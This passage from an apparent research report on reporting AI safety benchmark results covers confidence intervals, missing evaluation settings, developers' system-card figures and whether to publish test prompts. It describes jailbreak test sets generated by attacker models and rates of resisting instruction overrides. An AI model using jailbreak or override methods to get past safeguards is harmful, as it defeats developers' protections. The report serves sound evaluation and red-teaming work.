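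The network's document excludes refusal testing and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A harmful-output rate is a propensity, so the guidance covers neither of the main results from a small safety benchmark. Some of its advice still applies. For example, evaluators who refine their prompts or grading rubric over several rounds should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, which is most of what item 9 requires.

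ISED gives the clearest advice on uncertainty. It proposes that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. That matches the Wilson interval, while the Wald interval would be 76% to 90%. ISED adds that a second model with 87 correct answers might not be better, because the two intervals overlap. The conclusion is correct here, since totals that differ by four can't be significantly different in a paired test with one run per question. But overlap is generally a poor guide, and evaluators should report how many prompts only one of the models failed.

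Voluntary guidance also does little about evaluators who prefer not to disclose. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that regulators should make disclosure mandatory where companies use benchmark results to show regulatory compliance. Companies would have to report, among other things, how difficult the items are, whether anyone has tested for contamination and when the benchmark was last substantially updated. The paper concedes that this wouldn't stop companies from choosing flattering tests, but it would give outsiders something to challenge.

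### What developers and leaderboards report

Published results usually fall far short of the ten items. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked what was reported with each one. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The maximum response length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. No benchmark had a link to a preregistered plan.

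Developers and outsiders had both reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards and converted test logs, which can lack a setting that the developer gave in an appendix. But someone comparing scores on a leaderboard wouldn't see that appendix.

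Independent checks are rare too. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This threshold does not account for sampling error, so on a small benchmark some of these differences could be due to chance.

Figures on how often evaluators report uncertainty are harder to find. The survey by Machado and colleagues found few statistical tests, which suggests that many authors give only a percentage.

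The system cards that large developers publish with their models explain more about how readers should use the numbers. In the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, OpenAI says it built the conversations in its main set of harmful-content tests around cases in which its existing models didn't yet respond ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also says that it ran the tests without the product's additional safeguards, and that readers shouldn't directly compare most scores from older cards with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

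The card is less consistent about sample size and uncertainty. The text introducing those tests gives neither the number of conversations nor an interval. But OpenAI does give 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to trick a model into complying), and it reports that Astra's decline in one category of a set of tests with images isn't statistically significant.

The jailbreak results also show why prompt selection matters when comparing models. The prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and Astra refused more often than two of its predecessors. OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores for the older models are expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, which helps to show that Astra didn't only learn one attacker's patterns. But Astra still has the advantage of facing attacks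 designed for other models, and even a narrow interval wouldn't reveal that.

Decimals can sometimes help readers estimate a missing sample size. OpenAI reports a 99.99% success rate for Astra at resisting users who try to override higher-priority instructions. If that is a plain share of responses, there were at least about 6,700 of them, because one failure in any smaller number would round to 99.98% or lower. But the number of distinct attacks could be far smaller, and the interval depends mostly on that number.

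Anthropic separates its single-turn and multi-turn test results for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September 2026. As it did for Opus 5, it reports how the system prompt on its chat website affected the results.

Readers can interpret a margin of error only if they know how it was calculated. Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 gave the model's over-refusal rate as 0.08% ± 0.09%, a range that extends below zero. For the older Opus 4 in extended-thinking mode, the rate was 0.01% ± 0.07%. If this second range were a 95% Wald interval for a simple proportion, it would imply about 800 responses and less than a tenth of a failure, which is impossible. The margin must therefore come from a different calculation, perhaps one that uses weights or clusters.

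A dated list of changes is worth including in a report of any size. OpenAI keeps one at the top of its card, and on 22 September used it to disclose that it had corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a configuration error. A report on a small benchmark can disclose the correction of a mislabelled response in one line.

### Publishing or withholding the prompts

The description in item 2 can't fully replace the prompts themselves, which are the best evidence about a prompt set. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that some supposedly harmful prompts were harmless because they could read the prompts. But once prompts are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. A set of 100 prompts is especially vulnerable because a model can easily learn all of them.

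The other reason for withholding prompts is safety, which is a stronger reason for some prompts than for others. A working jailbreak or a detailed technical question about a pathogen might teach readers something dangerous, while a blunt request such as "How do I build a bomb?" would not. The harmful responses that a benchmark collects are usually more dangerous than its prompts, so an evaluator can often publish blunt prompts and keep the responses private.

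The most obvious compromise is to publish part of the set. ISED recommends holding some data back and comparing a model's results on the public and private parts to check for contamination. It adds that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use published items to generate similar training data. On a small benchmark, this check can detect only large effects, as with a comparison using newly written prompts. Publishing a sample is still worthwhile because it shows readers what the prompts are like, provided that the evaluator picks the prompts at random instead of choosing the best-written ones.

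An evaluator who can't publish any prompts still has several options:

- Describe the procedure. ISED suggests explaining how the team created and validated the dataset, with metadata and perhaps some synthetic examples. *The Benchmark Ceiling* draws the line in the same place, with openness about procedures, credentials and validity tests but not necessarily about the items in use.
- Show the full set to a few people. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and developers, who may need details of each failure in order to fix it. Readers then have to rely on the trusted body's judgement, so the report should name it and state what it checked.
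- Publish a hash of each prompt, as Weidener and colleagues did for the most dangerous requests in *RefusalBench*.
- Add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers to find and remove the file from their training data. It works only if they look for it.
- Let a third party run the tests. NIST is launching a testbed with sequestered data, meaning data that the developers taking part never receive. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary and the programme will start with a limited number of models and tasks. NIST itself warned against reading too much into early results because there are so few datasets.

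Evaluators can also replace the prompts in a small benchmark, which isn't an option with a large one. A small team can write 100 blunt requests in days. The evaluator can keep them private until the first results are out, then publish them so others can check the scores, and write a new, unfamiliar set for the next round. Scores from different rounds are then not directly comparable unless the evaluator also runs the older models on the new set. If replacing the prompts isn't practical, the evaluator can follow the advice that *Benchmark Contamination* gives for benchmarks whose generation procedure has to stay secret, and assume that the benchmark will degrade and name a date after which scores are no longer comparable.

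Even if the evaluator withholds the text of the prompts, they can nearly always publish a file with one row per response that identifies the prompt and its base prompt by number and lists the category, model, run and label. The file contains nothing that a developer could train on or an attacker could use. Readers can use it to recalculate every interval, compare two models prompt by prompt and resample whole clusters.
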